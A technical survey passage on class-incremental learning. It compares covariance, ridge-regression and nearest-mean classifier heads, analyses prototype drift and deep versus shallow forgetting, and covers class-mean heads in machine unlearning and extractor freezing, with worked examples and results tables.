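A covariance describes a class as one cloud around one mean. *FeNeC* (Książek, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2025) combined FeCAM with k-NN by splitting each class into clusters and letting the nearest cluster centres vote, weighted by inverse squared Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy after the last task rose from 62.0% to 63.3% on CIFAR-100 with 47 centres per class, and from 71.0% to 72.5% on ImageNet-100 with 43. Part of the gain came from retuning the other settings, and under the new settings the clusters added 0.8 and 0.5 points over a single centre. On TinyImageNet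 and ImageNet-R, one centre per class was best. Replacing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance lowered average incremental accuracy by 3.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on ImageNet-R. On these benchmarks, the shape of a class seems to matter more than whether it has several clusters.

### One covariance matrix for all classes

If every class uses the same covariance $\Sigma$, the part of the Mahalanobis distance that is quadratic in $f(x)$ is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is a linear head:

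$$w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which amounts to NCM on whitened features. In the example, class 3 gets weights (4.67, 3.33) and class 11 gets (2.67, 3.33). The second feature has the same weight for both classes, so the boundary between them depends only on the first feature.

*Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Hayes and Kanan, 2019) classifies features from a frozen deep network using a version of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) that learns from one image at a time. Streaming LDA (SLDA) stores a mean and a count for each class, and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Each new image updates its class's mean and count, and its deviation from that mean updates the covariance. A new class adds one mean and one count. Before inverting the covariance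 matrix, the method mixes in a very small multiple of the identity matrix to keep the calculation stable.

Because the update uses the class mean as it stands when the image arrives, the covariance depends somewhat on the order of the data. Hayes and Kanan expected gradual forgetting from this at most. Jučas and Pan (2026), in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, avoid it by storing sums: the number of images $n_c$ and the sum of features for each class, and one matrix $M=\sum_i f(x_i)f(x_i)^\top$ over all images. The shared covariance follows as

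$$\Sigma=\frac1N\Big(M-\sum_c n_c\,\mu_c\mu_c^\top\Big),$$

where $N$ is the total number of images. Sums do not depend on the order of their terms, so with fixed features the head is the same as if all the data had arrived together.

Hayes and Kanan trained an extractor on 100 ImageNet classes, froze it and then added the other 900 classes. They divided top-5 accuracy by that of a network trained on all the data, and averaged this ratio over the stages. SLDA scored 0.752 and took 30 minutes, while iCaRL, which kept training its extractor, scored 0.692 and took 62 hours. When SLDA kept the covariance from the first 100 classes instead of updating it, its score was 0.748. Updating the covariance helped more on CORe50, a collection of short videos of everyday objects, when classes arrived one after another. The initial covariance there came from only two classes, and updating it raised the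 score from 0.916 to 0.958.

The weak point of a shared covariance is its assumption that all classes have the same shape, but a separate covariance for each class needs many more images to estimate well. Khawand, Hanappe and Colliaux (2023), in *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, repeated the ImageNet experiment with separate covariances, and the score dropped from 0.752 to 0.677. A blend of the two, $\alpha\Sigma_c+(1-\alpha)\Sigma$ with $\alpha=0.55$, reached 0.801.

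Goswami and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. On CIFAR-100 with five added tasks, average incremental accuracy was 64.8% with Euclidean distance, 68.8% with a shared covariance and 70.9% with a separate one for each class. The rankings probably differ because FeCAM, their method, shrinks and normalizes each covariance matrix heavily, while Khawand and colleagues applied only light shrinkage before they tried blending.

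Jučas and Pan compared the options on the same features, taken from a random network never trained on images. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after the last of 20 tasks.

| Head | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean NCM | 15.0 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| Shared variances, no correlations | 15.9 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| FeCAM-style distance | 39.4 | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| Separate covariances, full Gaussian score | 37.6 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
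| Shared covariance | 45.3 | 30.8 | 39.7 |

The shared covariance performs best on all three datasets. Rescaling features by their variances alone hardly improves on NCM, so nearly all of the gain comes from correlations between features. These results use random features, which are an extreme case. NCM does far better on features from a pre-trained network, so the size of these gaps doesn't show how much a covariance would help there.

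### Ridge regression from accumulated sums

Ridge regression can use the same sums to fit a linear head directly. Let $h_i$ be the features of training image $i$, and let the target vector $t_i$ have a 1 for the image's class and 0 for every other class. The weights $V$ minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_i\lVert V^\top h_i-t_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert V\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution in one step,

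$$V=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}C,\qquad G=\sum_i h_ih_i^\top,\qquad C=\sum_i h_it_i^\top .$$

The Gram matrix $G$ sums products of features over all images, and each column of $C$ is the sum of one class's features. To add a class, the head adds the feature products from the new class's images to $G$, appends a column to $C$ and solves for $V$ again. An image's score for class $c$ is $h^\top v_c$, where $v_c$ is the class's column of $V$.

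In the two-class example, class 3 and class 11 contribute

$$\begin{pmatrix}29&8\\8&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\5&14\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}34&13\\13&19\end{pmatrix}=G .$$

The total and the columns of $C$, (9, 3) and (3, 6), are the same whichever class comes first. With fixed features and the same $\lambda$, the final weights therefore do not depend on the order of tasks and are exactly those that training on all the data together would give.

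The weights for old classes change as new classes arrive. With $\lambda=0$ and only class 3 in memory, the weights for class 3 are (0.26, 0.19). Once class 11 arrives, they become (0.28, −0.03), because a high second feature now indicates class 11. Unlike a softmax head trained only on new classes, the ridge head computes the new weights from sums that still include the old images' full contribution.

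A ridge head is non-parametric only in a loose sense. In statistics, a non-parametric method's complexity can grow with the data, as k-NN's does. A ridge head is an ordinary linear classifier with a weight for every feature and class, fitted to minimise a loss. Its only similarity to k-NN and NCM is that none of them uses gradient descent. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) uses the more accurate label "classifiers trained without gradient" for a group that includes k-NN, nearest-mean and SLDA heads.

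*RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts a random layer in front of the ridge head. The layer multiplies the 768 features of a pre-trained vision transformer by a fixed random matrix $R$ and applies a ReLU, giving $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(R^\top f(x))$ with 10,000 entries. $R$ is never trained, so learning new classes does not change it. Each entry of $h$ is a non-linear combination of the original features, so a boundary that is linear in $h$ can be curved in the original features. Without the ReLU, the combination stays linear, and accuracy did not improve however many entries they used.

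RanPAC can also adapt the extractor on the first task by training a small set of added parameters, then freeze it. This step depends on which classes come first. $\lambda$ can also depend on the class order, since the method chooses it again after each task by cross-validation. The ablation gives final accuracy in per cent after ten tasks. Cars is a dataset of car models.

| Head | First-task adaptation | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Cars |
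|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine NCM | no | 83.4 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| Ridge | no | 87.0 | 67.6 | 62.2 |
| Ridge, random layer | no | 89.0 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| Ridge | yes | 90.6 | 73.9 | 73.0 |
| Ridge, random layer | yes | 92.2 | 77.9 | 77.5 |

On unadapted features, replacing NCM with ridge regression gained between 3.6 and 24.5 points on these datasets, but the two tied at 73.1% on another dataset, OmniBenchmark. McDonnell and colleagues explain the gain by correlations between class means, which the inverse of $G$ largely removes. They also report that RanPAC beats a linear softmax head trained on all classes together. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the softmax head was evidently not the best possible linear head. On Cars it reached only 51.7%, well below the plain ridge head on the same features.

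An alternative to random features is to take more features from the network itself. Ahrens, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Read Between the Layers*, joined the features of a transformer's last six layers and fitted one ridge head to them. For up to 32% of classes, a head on one of the other five layers was more accurate than a head on the final layer.

In *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), ridge regression consistently outperformed plain class means (NCM) on fixed features derived from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Regression targets of 1 and −1 did as well as or better than 1 and 0 in most settings. Covariance heads are still used as baselines, and *TAP* (2026) runs both FeCAM and the blended-covariance method on frozen CLIP features.

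Ridge regression can also do poorly. With Jučas and Pan's random features, it trailed the shared-covariance head by 7.5 points on CIFAR-100, and on TinyImageNet its accuracy fell to 5.5%, below NCM, and varied widely between runs. McDonnell and colleagues warn that their method depends entirely on a good general-purpose extractor and is unlikely to work as well with networks trained from scratch.

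### Memory

For 1,000 classes and 768 features in 32-bit numbers, the class means take 1,000 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 3 MB. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so storing each distinct entry once takes 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 numbers, or 1.18 MB. The totals below count covariance entries this way.

| Head | What it stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| NCM | 1,000 means | 3.1 MB |
| SLDA | means and one covariance | 4.3 MB |
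| Ridge, original features | class sums and Gram matrix | 4.3 MB |
| RanPAC, 10,000 random features | class sums, Gram matrix and random matrix | 271 MB |
| FeCAM | means and 1,000 covariances | 1.2 GB |
| k-NN, 1,300 images per class | 1.3 million feature vectors | 4.0 GB |

FeCAM's covariances would take about three and a half times as much memory as the vision transformer that produces the features, which has some 84 million parameters. One covariance takes as much space as 385 feature vectors, so storing every vector uses less memory for classes with fewer than 385 images. Most of RanPAC's memory is the 200 MB Gram matrix, which is necessary only for learning more classes. Classification uses the random matrix and the final weights, which together take about 71 MB.

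Stored images can take more space than any of these heads except k-NN. Hayes and Kanan give 3.0 GB as the size of 20 exemplars per class for 1,000 ImageNet classes. The memory needed for separate covariances has still influenced later designs. *AnaCP* (2025) generates artificial features of old classes to fit its final head, and draws them all from one shared covariance so that it doesn't have to store a matrix for each class.

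## Why forgetting moves from the output layer into the features

A nearest-class-mean (NCM) head has no output weights that training on new classes could lower, but training still changes the feature extractor. In the running example, training on the second task changes the features of images from classes 1 to 10, while the stored prototypes are still the means of their old features.

If an NCM head keeps its old prototypes unchanged, an old class can lose accuracy only if its images' features have moved or a newly added class has a prototype closer to them.

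### Stale prototypes and lost separability

Suppose a network learns class $c$ in task $s$ and then trains on further tasks up to task $t$. Let $\mu_c^{s}$ be the prototype stored after task $s$, and $\mu_c^{t}$ the mean that the same training images would have under the current extractor. Yu and colleagues define the drift of the prototype as the difference,

$$\Delta_c = \mu_c^{t} - \mu_c^{s} .$$

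An exemplar-free method cannot compute $\Delta_c$, because $\mu_c^{t}$ requires the old images. Researchers can set those images aside and use them only to measure $\Delta_c$. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk did this after the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks. They recomputed the means of all 90 old classes and recorded how far each maintained prototype was from the true mean.

The number of wrong predictions depends on the direction of the drift as well as its length. Drift lengths are also hard to compare between differently trained networks, because doubling every feature would double every distance without changing any prediction.

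Suppose class A has its prototype at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). Further training moves the features of both classes by (3, 0), so the true means are now (3, 0) and (7, 0). An image of class A at its new mean is 3 away from A's stored prototype but only 1 away from B's, so the NCM head assigns it to B, even though the true means are still 4 apart. The head would classify the image correctly with oracle prototypes, which are recomputed from the old data.

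In general, if an image's features move by $d$ while the prototypes $a$ and $b$ stay where they are, the difference between its squared distances to them changes by

$$2\,d^\top(b-a) .$$

For an image at A's mean, the difference starts at 0 − 16 = −16. The drift adds 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which makes it +8, so B is now closer. A drift of (0, 3) would have the same length but add nothing, and the image would stay in class A. Only movement along the line between two prototypes affects the choice between them, and an image that starts at one prototype is closer to the other once it has moved more than halfway along that line.

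New classes make the problem worse because their prototypes come from the current extractor. Suppose the latest task adds class C, with its prototype at (7, 2). An image of class B at (7, 0) is at distance 3 from B's stored prototype and 2 from C's, so the head assigns it to C. In *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Xu and Krawczyk describe how drift biases an NCM head toward the most recently trained classes. Task-recency bias can therefore return even when the head has no trained weights.

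Suppose instead that training moves the two old classes very close together, with A's mean at (3, 0) and B's at (3.1, 0). Recomputing the prototypes no longer helps much, because the features of the two classes' images are nearly indistinguishable. The table gives the accuracy on A and B in each case, assuming that both classes are equally common and form round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1.

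| Position of the classes | Stored prototypes | Oracle prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Before drift: (0, 0) and (4, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Both moved by (3, 0) | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| Moved to (3, 0) and (3.1, 0) | 51.1% | 52.0% |

The common shift lowers accuracy by 39.8 points. Oracle prototypes recover all of them, so the loss comes from stale statistics. When the classes merge, oracle prototypes recover less than one point, and the other 45.7 are lost because the classes have become less separable. For two round clouds of equal width, no head can exceed 52.0% accuracy on these features. If the clouds had different shapes, a head that stores covariances might still separate them, but no head can separate the classes once their images have the same feature distribution.

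Stale statistics and lost separability need different remedies. Estimating the drift and moving the old prototypes can repair stale statistics. Lost separability has to be prevented during training, because afterward the features no longer contain the information needed to tell the classes apart.

In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) measured both errors on ten-task CIFAR-100. They trained one ResNet-18 with labels, using Learning without Forgetting, and another without labels, using CaSSLe, which keeps new features predictive of old ones. They classified images from the first two or three tasks with stored prototypes, oracle prototypes and prototypes from a network trained jointly on all data seen so far. Oracle prototypes closed most of the gap between stored prototypes and the jointly trained network.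 Even a correction estimated without old images raised accuracy on the first three tasks by around 38% in the network trained without labels.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues conclude that the features needed for earlier tasks suffered very little forgetting. Their experiment supports this only for networks trained with a penalty on change, since both training methods include one. It does not measure how much separability survives when the extractor is trained without such a penalty.

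### Replacing the head of an unprotected network

In 2020, Yu and colleagues finetuned networks on a sequence of tasks with no exemplars and no protection against forgetting, and compared three combinations of training loss and head. The first network used a softmax for both training and testing. The second trained with a softmax, but at test time an NCM head classified the features from its last block. The third never had an output layer. It trained with a triplet loss and used an NCM head.

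The triplet loss works on three images at a time, an anchor, another image of the same class and an image of a different class. If $d_+$ is the anchor's distance to the image of its own class and $d_-$ its distance to the other one, the loss is

$$L=\max(0,\; d_+-d_-+m) .$$

The loss is zero once the image of the other class is farther away than the image of the same class by at least the margin $m$. Training with this loss arranges the features by distance, which an NCM head uses to classify.

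The softmax network was the most accurate after the first task, but its accuracy fell sharply as tasks were added. Classifying the softmax-trained features with an NCM head led to similar forgetting. The triplet-trained network forgot much less. Yu and colleagues report gains of 23.9 points on CUB-200, 32.6 on CIFAR-100 and 42.9 on a subset of ImageNet.

In the experiments where changing the head raised accuracy by 10 points or more, the prototypes stayed closer to the current features. Łapacz and colleagues recomputed them from stored exemplars, and the prompt methods in the STABLE comparison kept a pre-trained extractor fairly stable. Yu and colleagues did neither, and their NCM head on softmax features didn't bring a similar gain. Their network could no longer lose accuracy through its output weights, but it lost about as much through its features.

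Without oracle prototypes, the comparison cannot distinguish stale statistics from lost separability. It also doesn't establish why the triplet loss helped. One possible reason is that it stops producing gradients once the new classes are far enough apart, while cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores apart and so keeps changing the extractor.

Training with a softmax loss does not have to destroy the features if something limits how much they change. Gomez-Villa and colleagues used cross-entropy for their network trained on labelled data, and oracle prototypes still recovered most of its accuracy on old classes. Yu and colleagues had earlier concluded that softmax training, though well established for a single task, is not the best choice for a sequence. That conclusion was reasonable for unprotected finetuning, but later results make it less general.

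### A bound on how much predictions can change

How much an extractor may change before predictions fail is the subject of a theorem in the STABLE paper. Li and colleagues consider heads whose scores depend only on features, with no separately trained class weights. Let $\theta$ stand for all the network's trainable parameters, and $\theta_t^\star$ for their values at the end of task $t$. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

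$$\gamma_t(x,y;\theta)=s_{t,y}(x;\theta)-\max_{c\ne y}s_{t,c}(x;\theta).$$

A positive margin means a correct prediction. Margin erosion is the amount by which later training reduces it, $\gamma_t(x,y;\theta_t^\star)-\gamma_t(x,y;\theta)$.

The theorem rests on one assumption, called local score stability. Within some neighbourhood of $\theta_t^\star$, no class score may change by more than a constant $C_s$ times the distance that the parameters have moved:

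$$\max_c\,\lvert s_{t,c}(x;\theta)-s_{t,c}(x;\theta_t^\star)\rvert\le C_s\lVert\theta-\theta_t^\star\rVert\quad\text{for every input } x .$$

Under this assumption,

$$\gamma_t(x,y;\theta_t^\star)-\gamma_t(x,y;\theta)\le 2C_s\lVert\theta-\theta_t^\star\rVert .$$

The score of the true class can fall by at most $C_s\lVert\theta-\theta_t^\star\rVert$. Each competing score can rise by at most the same amount, so their maximum can also rise by at most that amount. Adding the two changes gives the factor of 2.

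In an invented example, the true class scores 0.80, its closest competitor scores 0.50, and $C_s=0.5$. If the parameters move a distance of 0.2, each score changes by at most 0.1, so the margin is still at least 0.10. At a distance of 0.3, the theorem no longer guarantees a correct prediction. The prediction may still be correct beyond that distance, because the theorem only gives an upper limit on how much the margin shrinks.

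This margin compares an image's class only with other classes learned up to task $t$. An image can keep its full margin over every other old class and still be misclassified as a class added later, as the image of class B was when class C was added. The theorem therefore limits confusion among old classes but does not rule out recency bias.

The setup also has the class prototypes follow the current features. In the example where A and B both move by (3, 0), prototypes that moved with them would leave every distance, and therefore every margin, unchanged. With stored prototypes, the margin of an image at A's mean, measured in squared distances, falls from 16 to −8. The proof still works for stored prototypes if the assumption holds for the scores the head computes from them, but $C_s$ may have to be much larger.

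Li and colleagues tested the bound on a network trained with their own optimizer, which limits how far the parameters move in each task. They estimated $C_s$ from measurements after each pass over the data, and the bound held at the steps they checked in between. Margin erosion and forgetting also rose together, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 at three points in the sequence. A high correlation is expected because an image becomes misclassified only when its margin disappears.

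### The collapse of a plain LoRA network

The same paper contains the most extreme example of an NCM head failing. Li and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on about 21,000 ImageNet categories, froze its original weights, and trained only about 0.44 million LoRA parameters, which form small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. They split ImageNet-R into 100 tasks of two classes each, trained for 40 passes per task with the Adam optimizer, and classified with a whitened NCM head.

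This run ended at 0.66% accuracy, barely above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes. The same LoRA network reached 79.9% when trained on all classes together, so it had enough capacity for the problem. The 50-task CIFAR-100 run ended just as badly, as did a run on ImageNet-A-100, a 100-class set of difficult photographs. The ImageNet-A-100 run ended at 1.25%, where guessing would give 1%.

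The model also had trouble with new classes. Each of the 100 tasks contributes at most one point to the average, so a final score of 0.66% means accuracy on the two newest classes was at most 66%. Average forgetting was 60.2 points, which implies that a typical task peaked at only about 61%.

The Adam optimizer was one suspected cause. It scales each step using running averages of past gradients, so if those averages carry over into a new task, the first steps are scaled for the old one. When Li and colleagues reset the averages at every task, forgetting rose to 89.9 points, so task accuracy must have peaked at around 90%. Final accuracy was still only 0.77%. The reset appears to have helped the network learn new classes but not keep old ones.

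The head never recomputes the prototype (mean) of an earlier class, which matters for interpreting this collapse. By the end, the oldest prototypes came from an extractor 99 tasks out of date, and the covariance used for whitening combined features from all 100 versions of the extractor.

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to unrestrained drift that wears away old margins at each change of task. The number of changes clearly matters, since Learning without Forgetting, trained with Adam on the same images, scored 71.7% with ten tasks and 0.44% with a hundred. Li and colleagues did not report a run with oracle prototypes, so the 0.66% could come mostly from misplaced prototypes, in which case recomputing them would restore much of the accuracy, or from features that no longer separate the classes.

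Another experiment in the paper shows that accuracy can fall even without stale prototypes. CLIP can classify images from categories outside the training sequence by comparing their features with those of written class names. The current network computes both sets of features, so there are no stored prototypes to go out of date. Before incremental training, CLIP recognised 88.4% of images in Food101, a dataset of dishes. After LoRA training with Adam, it recognised 58.7% following ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 36.6% following ten ImageNet-A-100 tasks. Training had damaged the features or the match between image and text features. If it had damaged only the match, the images could still be separable.

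### Deep and shallow forgetting

A linear probe can show whether old classes are still separable. Researchers freeze the extractor, pass images of the old classes through it and train a new linear head on the features. Because this requires the old data, an incremental learner could not use the probe, which serves only for measurement, like an oracle prototype. *Class-incremental learning* research took the method from representation learning, and *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defined representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy between two points in the sequence.

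Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, use the probe to distinguish two kinds of forgetting. Let $A_{ij}$ be the network's accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $A^\star_{ij}$ the accuracy of a linear probe at the same point. Then

$$F^{\text{shallow}}_{i\to j}=A_{jj}-A_{ij},\qquad F^{\text{deep}}_{i\to j}=A^\star_{jj}-A^\star_{ij}.$$

Deep forgetting corresponds to a loss of separability in the features. Shallow forgetting is the total drop in performance at the output. The part of that drop that a probe can recover comes from a head that no longer fits the features. In an NCM head, stale prototypes can cause this mismatch.

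Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks with replay, mixing stored old images into each batch, and varied the share of old data they kept. A small share prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting declined much more slowly as the share grew, and the gap between the two closed only when nearly all the old data was available. In one experiment with four CIFAR-100 tasks, 5% of the old images and only ten features, shallow forgetting was 52.3 points and deep forgetting was 26.2. When the network was given each image's task label, shallow forgetting was 18.5 points and deep forgetting was 14.9, so most of the gap disappeared.

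The gap arises because the network fits the few replayed images too closely. Their features contract around their class means, while the features of other images from the same classes stay more spread out. Many boundaries then separate the replayed images perfectly, but most of these boundaries misclassify some of the other images. The means of the replayed images also lie farther from the centre of feature space than the true class means do. NCM heads that compute prototypes from these few exemplars therefore have a systematic error in addition to the ordinary sampling error.

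Without replay, the features of old classes move in a characteristic way. Late in training, the features of each current class cluster around their mean, and the output weights align with those means, a pattern called neural collapse. Lanzillotta and colleagues define the active subspace as the span of the current class means after subtracting the overall mean. For $K$ current classes, it has at most $K-1$ dimensions.

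During training on CIFAR-100, the part of each old class mean that lay in the active subspace fell to nearly zero shortly after each change of task, as low as for classes the network had not yet seen. What remained of an old class lay in directions that the current classes do not use. A linear probe can use that remainder, but a head whose weights lie in the active subspace cannot. A prototype stored before the change can be far from the class's new mean even if the class is still separable.

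The remainder is vulnerable to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In the idealised late phase of training, with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the mean of an old class outside the active subspace becomes

$$\mu_c(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-t_0}\,\mu_{c}^{\perp}(t_0) ,$$

where $\mu_c^\perp(t_0)$ is its part in the unused directions when that phase begins. The CIFAR-100 runs used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, so each step multiplies the mean by 0.99999. A task had about 15,600 steps. Even if the formula applied to all of them, 86% of the mean would remain. The decay is slow at these settings, which fits the finding that some separability survives without replay.

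To relate class means to separability, Lanzillotta and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between two class means divided by the total variance of both classes:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(c,c')=\frac{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c+\Sigma_{c'})} .$$

In the two-dimensional example, the ratio is 16/4 = 4 before the drift and still 4 after both classes move by (3, 0). It falls to 0.0025 when the classes land almost on the same point. In the paper's model, any amount of replay keeps this ratio from approaching zero, however long training continues. The model describes the limit of very long training and assumes that replayed classes lie somewhere between forgotten and fully learned ones, so it does not predict how many replayed images are enough in practice.

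Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, probed a ResNet-18 trained on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with no replay or other protection. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, while probe accuracy at the last layer fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%. The first three of the network's four blocks lost nothing, so the damage was concentrated in the last block, which produces the features the head uses. The main directions of those features had turned by an average of 79 degrees. Old prototypes would be of little use after such a rotation, even though a new linear head can still separate many of the images. The paper elsewhere gives 63.0% as the starting accuracy for the same task, so the exact percentages need some caution.

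*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested whether realigning the features with a linear map can restore performance on an old task. The map restored most of the performance, but recovery was complete for only one training method, Learning without Forgetting. Some of the loss was therefore due to misalignment that a linear map can correct, and some was probably due to information missing from the features.

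Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no deep forgetting in pre-trained networks, even with very little replay. They tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on bird species, each over ten tasks. This suggests that stale statistics may explain much of the LoRA collapse, because that network was also pre-trained. However, the LoRA network was trained on ten times as many tasks, at five times the learning rate of Lanzillotta's transformer, and nobody appears to have probed its features afterwards.

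### Why a good probe score is not proof of memory

A probe can succeed on an old task even if the network has kept nothing specific to that task. Features learned for dogs and lorries may also separate cats from buses. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* examines this problem with two measures, using networks finetuned on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, another subset of ImageNet.

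Relative forgetting divides the accuracy lost after a task by the accuracy gained while learning it. Let $p_0$ be the probe's accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it, $p_1$ its accuracy just afterwards and $p_2$ its accuracy some tasks later. Relative forgetting is then

$$\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1-p_0} .$$

Suppose a probe scores 60% on a task before the network trains on it, 85% just afterwards and 62% a few tasks later. The absolute loss is 23 points, but training had raised the score by only 25 points, so relative forgetting is 92%. In the experiments, the networks lost nearly all of what they gained from each task except the first few, in the features as well as at the output.

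To find out why, the researchers trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. This network had nothing specific to that task to remember, but it could learn useful features from the others. Immediately after the task, probes scored 12 to 23 points higher on the network that had trained on it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was only 0.1 to 2.3 points, with uncertainties of similar size. Almost everything the probes found at that point could have come from other tasks, including what seemed to survive from the earliest ones.

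*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to what it was before the network trained on that task.

These findings complicate the claim that a little replay preserves the features. With 20 stored images per class, the comparison with the left-out task showed no clear sign that replay had kept task-specific information, whereas Learning without Forgetting did keep some. The two lines of work address different questions, though. An oracle head would classify old images equally well whether the useful features survived from the old task or came from a later one. Their origin matters for claims that a network has retained what it learned, and for how much it could have learned. When the researchers combined the features of network copies saved after every task, accuracy on an unseen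 task rose by 27.4% after the first task, compared with 9.3% for the finetuned network.

### Class means and deliberate forgetting

Machine unlearning has the reverse goal of making a trained network forget certain data. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, examined methods that remove whole classes from an image classifier. Most of them brought accuracy on the unwanted class close to zero, but linear probes could still recognise it. The methods had mainly turned the class's output weights away from its features. Training only the output layer usually removed the class just as well.

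Gao and colleagues then replaced the output layer with class means. At the start of each pass over the data, they computed the mean features of every class, including the unwanted one, subtracted the overall mean and scaled the results to length one. They used these vectors as fixed output weights for that pass, while the unlearning method trained only the extractor. Training could no longer suppress the class by changing the output weights, so any forgetting had to happen in the features. Unlike an exemplar-free learner, Gao and colleagues had all the data, so they could update the means and avoid most of the error from outdated ones.

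They combined this head with five unlearning methods. Random label trains on the unwanted images with wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the most relevant parameters. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the unwanted class and lowers it on the others. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to give different outputs from the original on that class. UNSIR uses generated noise to reduce accuracy on the class, then restores accuracy on the rest. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the one CIFAR-10 class that the methods removed.

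| Method | Trained head: output | Trained head: probe | Class-mean head: output | Class-mean head: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 68.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 33.8 | 60.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 12.9 | 31.2 |

With the class-mean head, the output and the probe agree much more closely. For random label and SalUn, this agreement mostly shows that the class is still in the features. UNSIR removed far more from the features than with a trained head, and accuracy on the other nine classes was 91.8% with either head. For NegGrad+, the probe score did not improve.

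A network retrained from scratch without the unwanted class is a reference point. Gao and colleagues state that their class-mean versions consistently have lower probe accuracy than this network, but the retrained network scored 77.4% in the same experiment, lower than random label and SalUn. On CIFAR-100, probe accuracy on a class was 85.2% for a network that had never trained on it, higher than the 75.0% for one that had.

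The reference point varies a lot between studies. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also probed a ResNet-18 retrained without a CIFAR-10 class, and found an accuracy of 45.1%, against 98.2% for the original network. Gao and colleagues used the same dataset and architecture, so much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how the networks and probes were trained.

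## Freezing the feature extractor or limiting how far it moves

The surest way to keep stored prototypes correct is to stop training the feature extractor. An image then has the same features after the last task as after the first, so class means, covariances and regression sums stay exact. Old classes can lose accuracy only because new classes compete with them.

The drawback is that the extractor learns nothing from new classes. If the first task is to tell oranges from limes, colour is enough, and the network may learn to ignore shape. When a later task adds lemons and bananas, which are both yellow, their features may overlap almost completely, and no head can separate them. How often this happens depends on what the extractor learned before it was frozen.

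### Freezing after the first task

FeTrIL, a method from 2023, trains a network on the first task, freezes it, and from then on trains only a linear classifier on its features. The classifier needs examples of the old classes, and FeTrIL makes them out of new images. If a new image $x$ belongs to class $n$, subtracting that class's mean from its features and adding the stored mean of an old class $o$ gives an artificial example of class $o$:

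$$\tilde f_o(x)=f(x)-\mu_n+\mu_o .$$

In the earlier two-class example, class 11 has mean (1, 2) and class 3 has mean (3, 1), so every image of class 11 moves by (2, −1). The images at (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2) become (3, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 1), which are the training images of class 3. The match is perfect only because both classes have the same shape. With real data, the translated features have the mean of the old class but the spread of the new one.

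The method translates a new image's features, using an old class's stored mean, to make an artificial example of that class. Each new image can supply one such example for every old class, so examples of new classes no longer outnumber those of old classes when the classifier trains. The method depends on freezing the feature extractor, because the artificial examples land in the right place only if the stored means are still correct.

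The borrowed spread seems to lower accuracy only slightly when the first task is large. On TinyImageNet with half the classes in the first task, *FeTrIL++* (2024) reports an accuracy for FeTrIL of 53.3% when the other classes arrive in five tasks and 51.6% when they arrive in twenty. The upper bounds, presumably from training the classifier on real features of the old classes, are 55.3% and 55.1%.

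Accuracy depends heavily on that large first task. *CI-CBM* (2026) reports that exemplar-free methods often focus on learning good features in a first phase that covers around half of all classes. Xu and Krawczyk instead used tasks of equal size in their study of prototype rehearsal. On CIFAR-100, FeTrIL finished at 34.9% with ten classes per task and 23.3% with five. FeCAM, which also freezes its extractor after the first task, finished at 32.4% with ten classes per task, compared with 62.1% in its original test with 50 classes in the first task.

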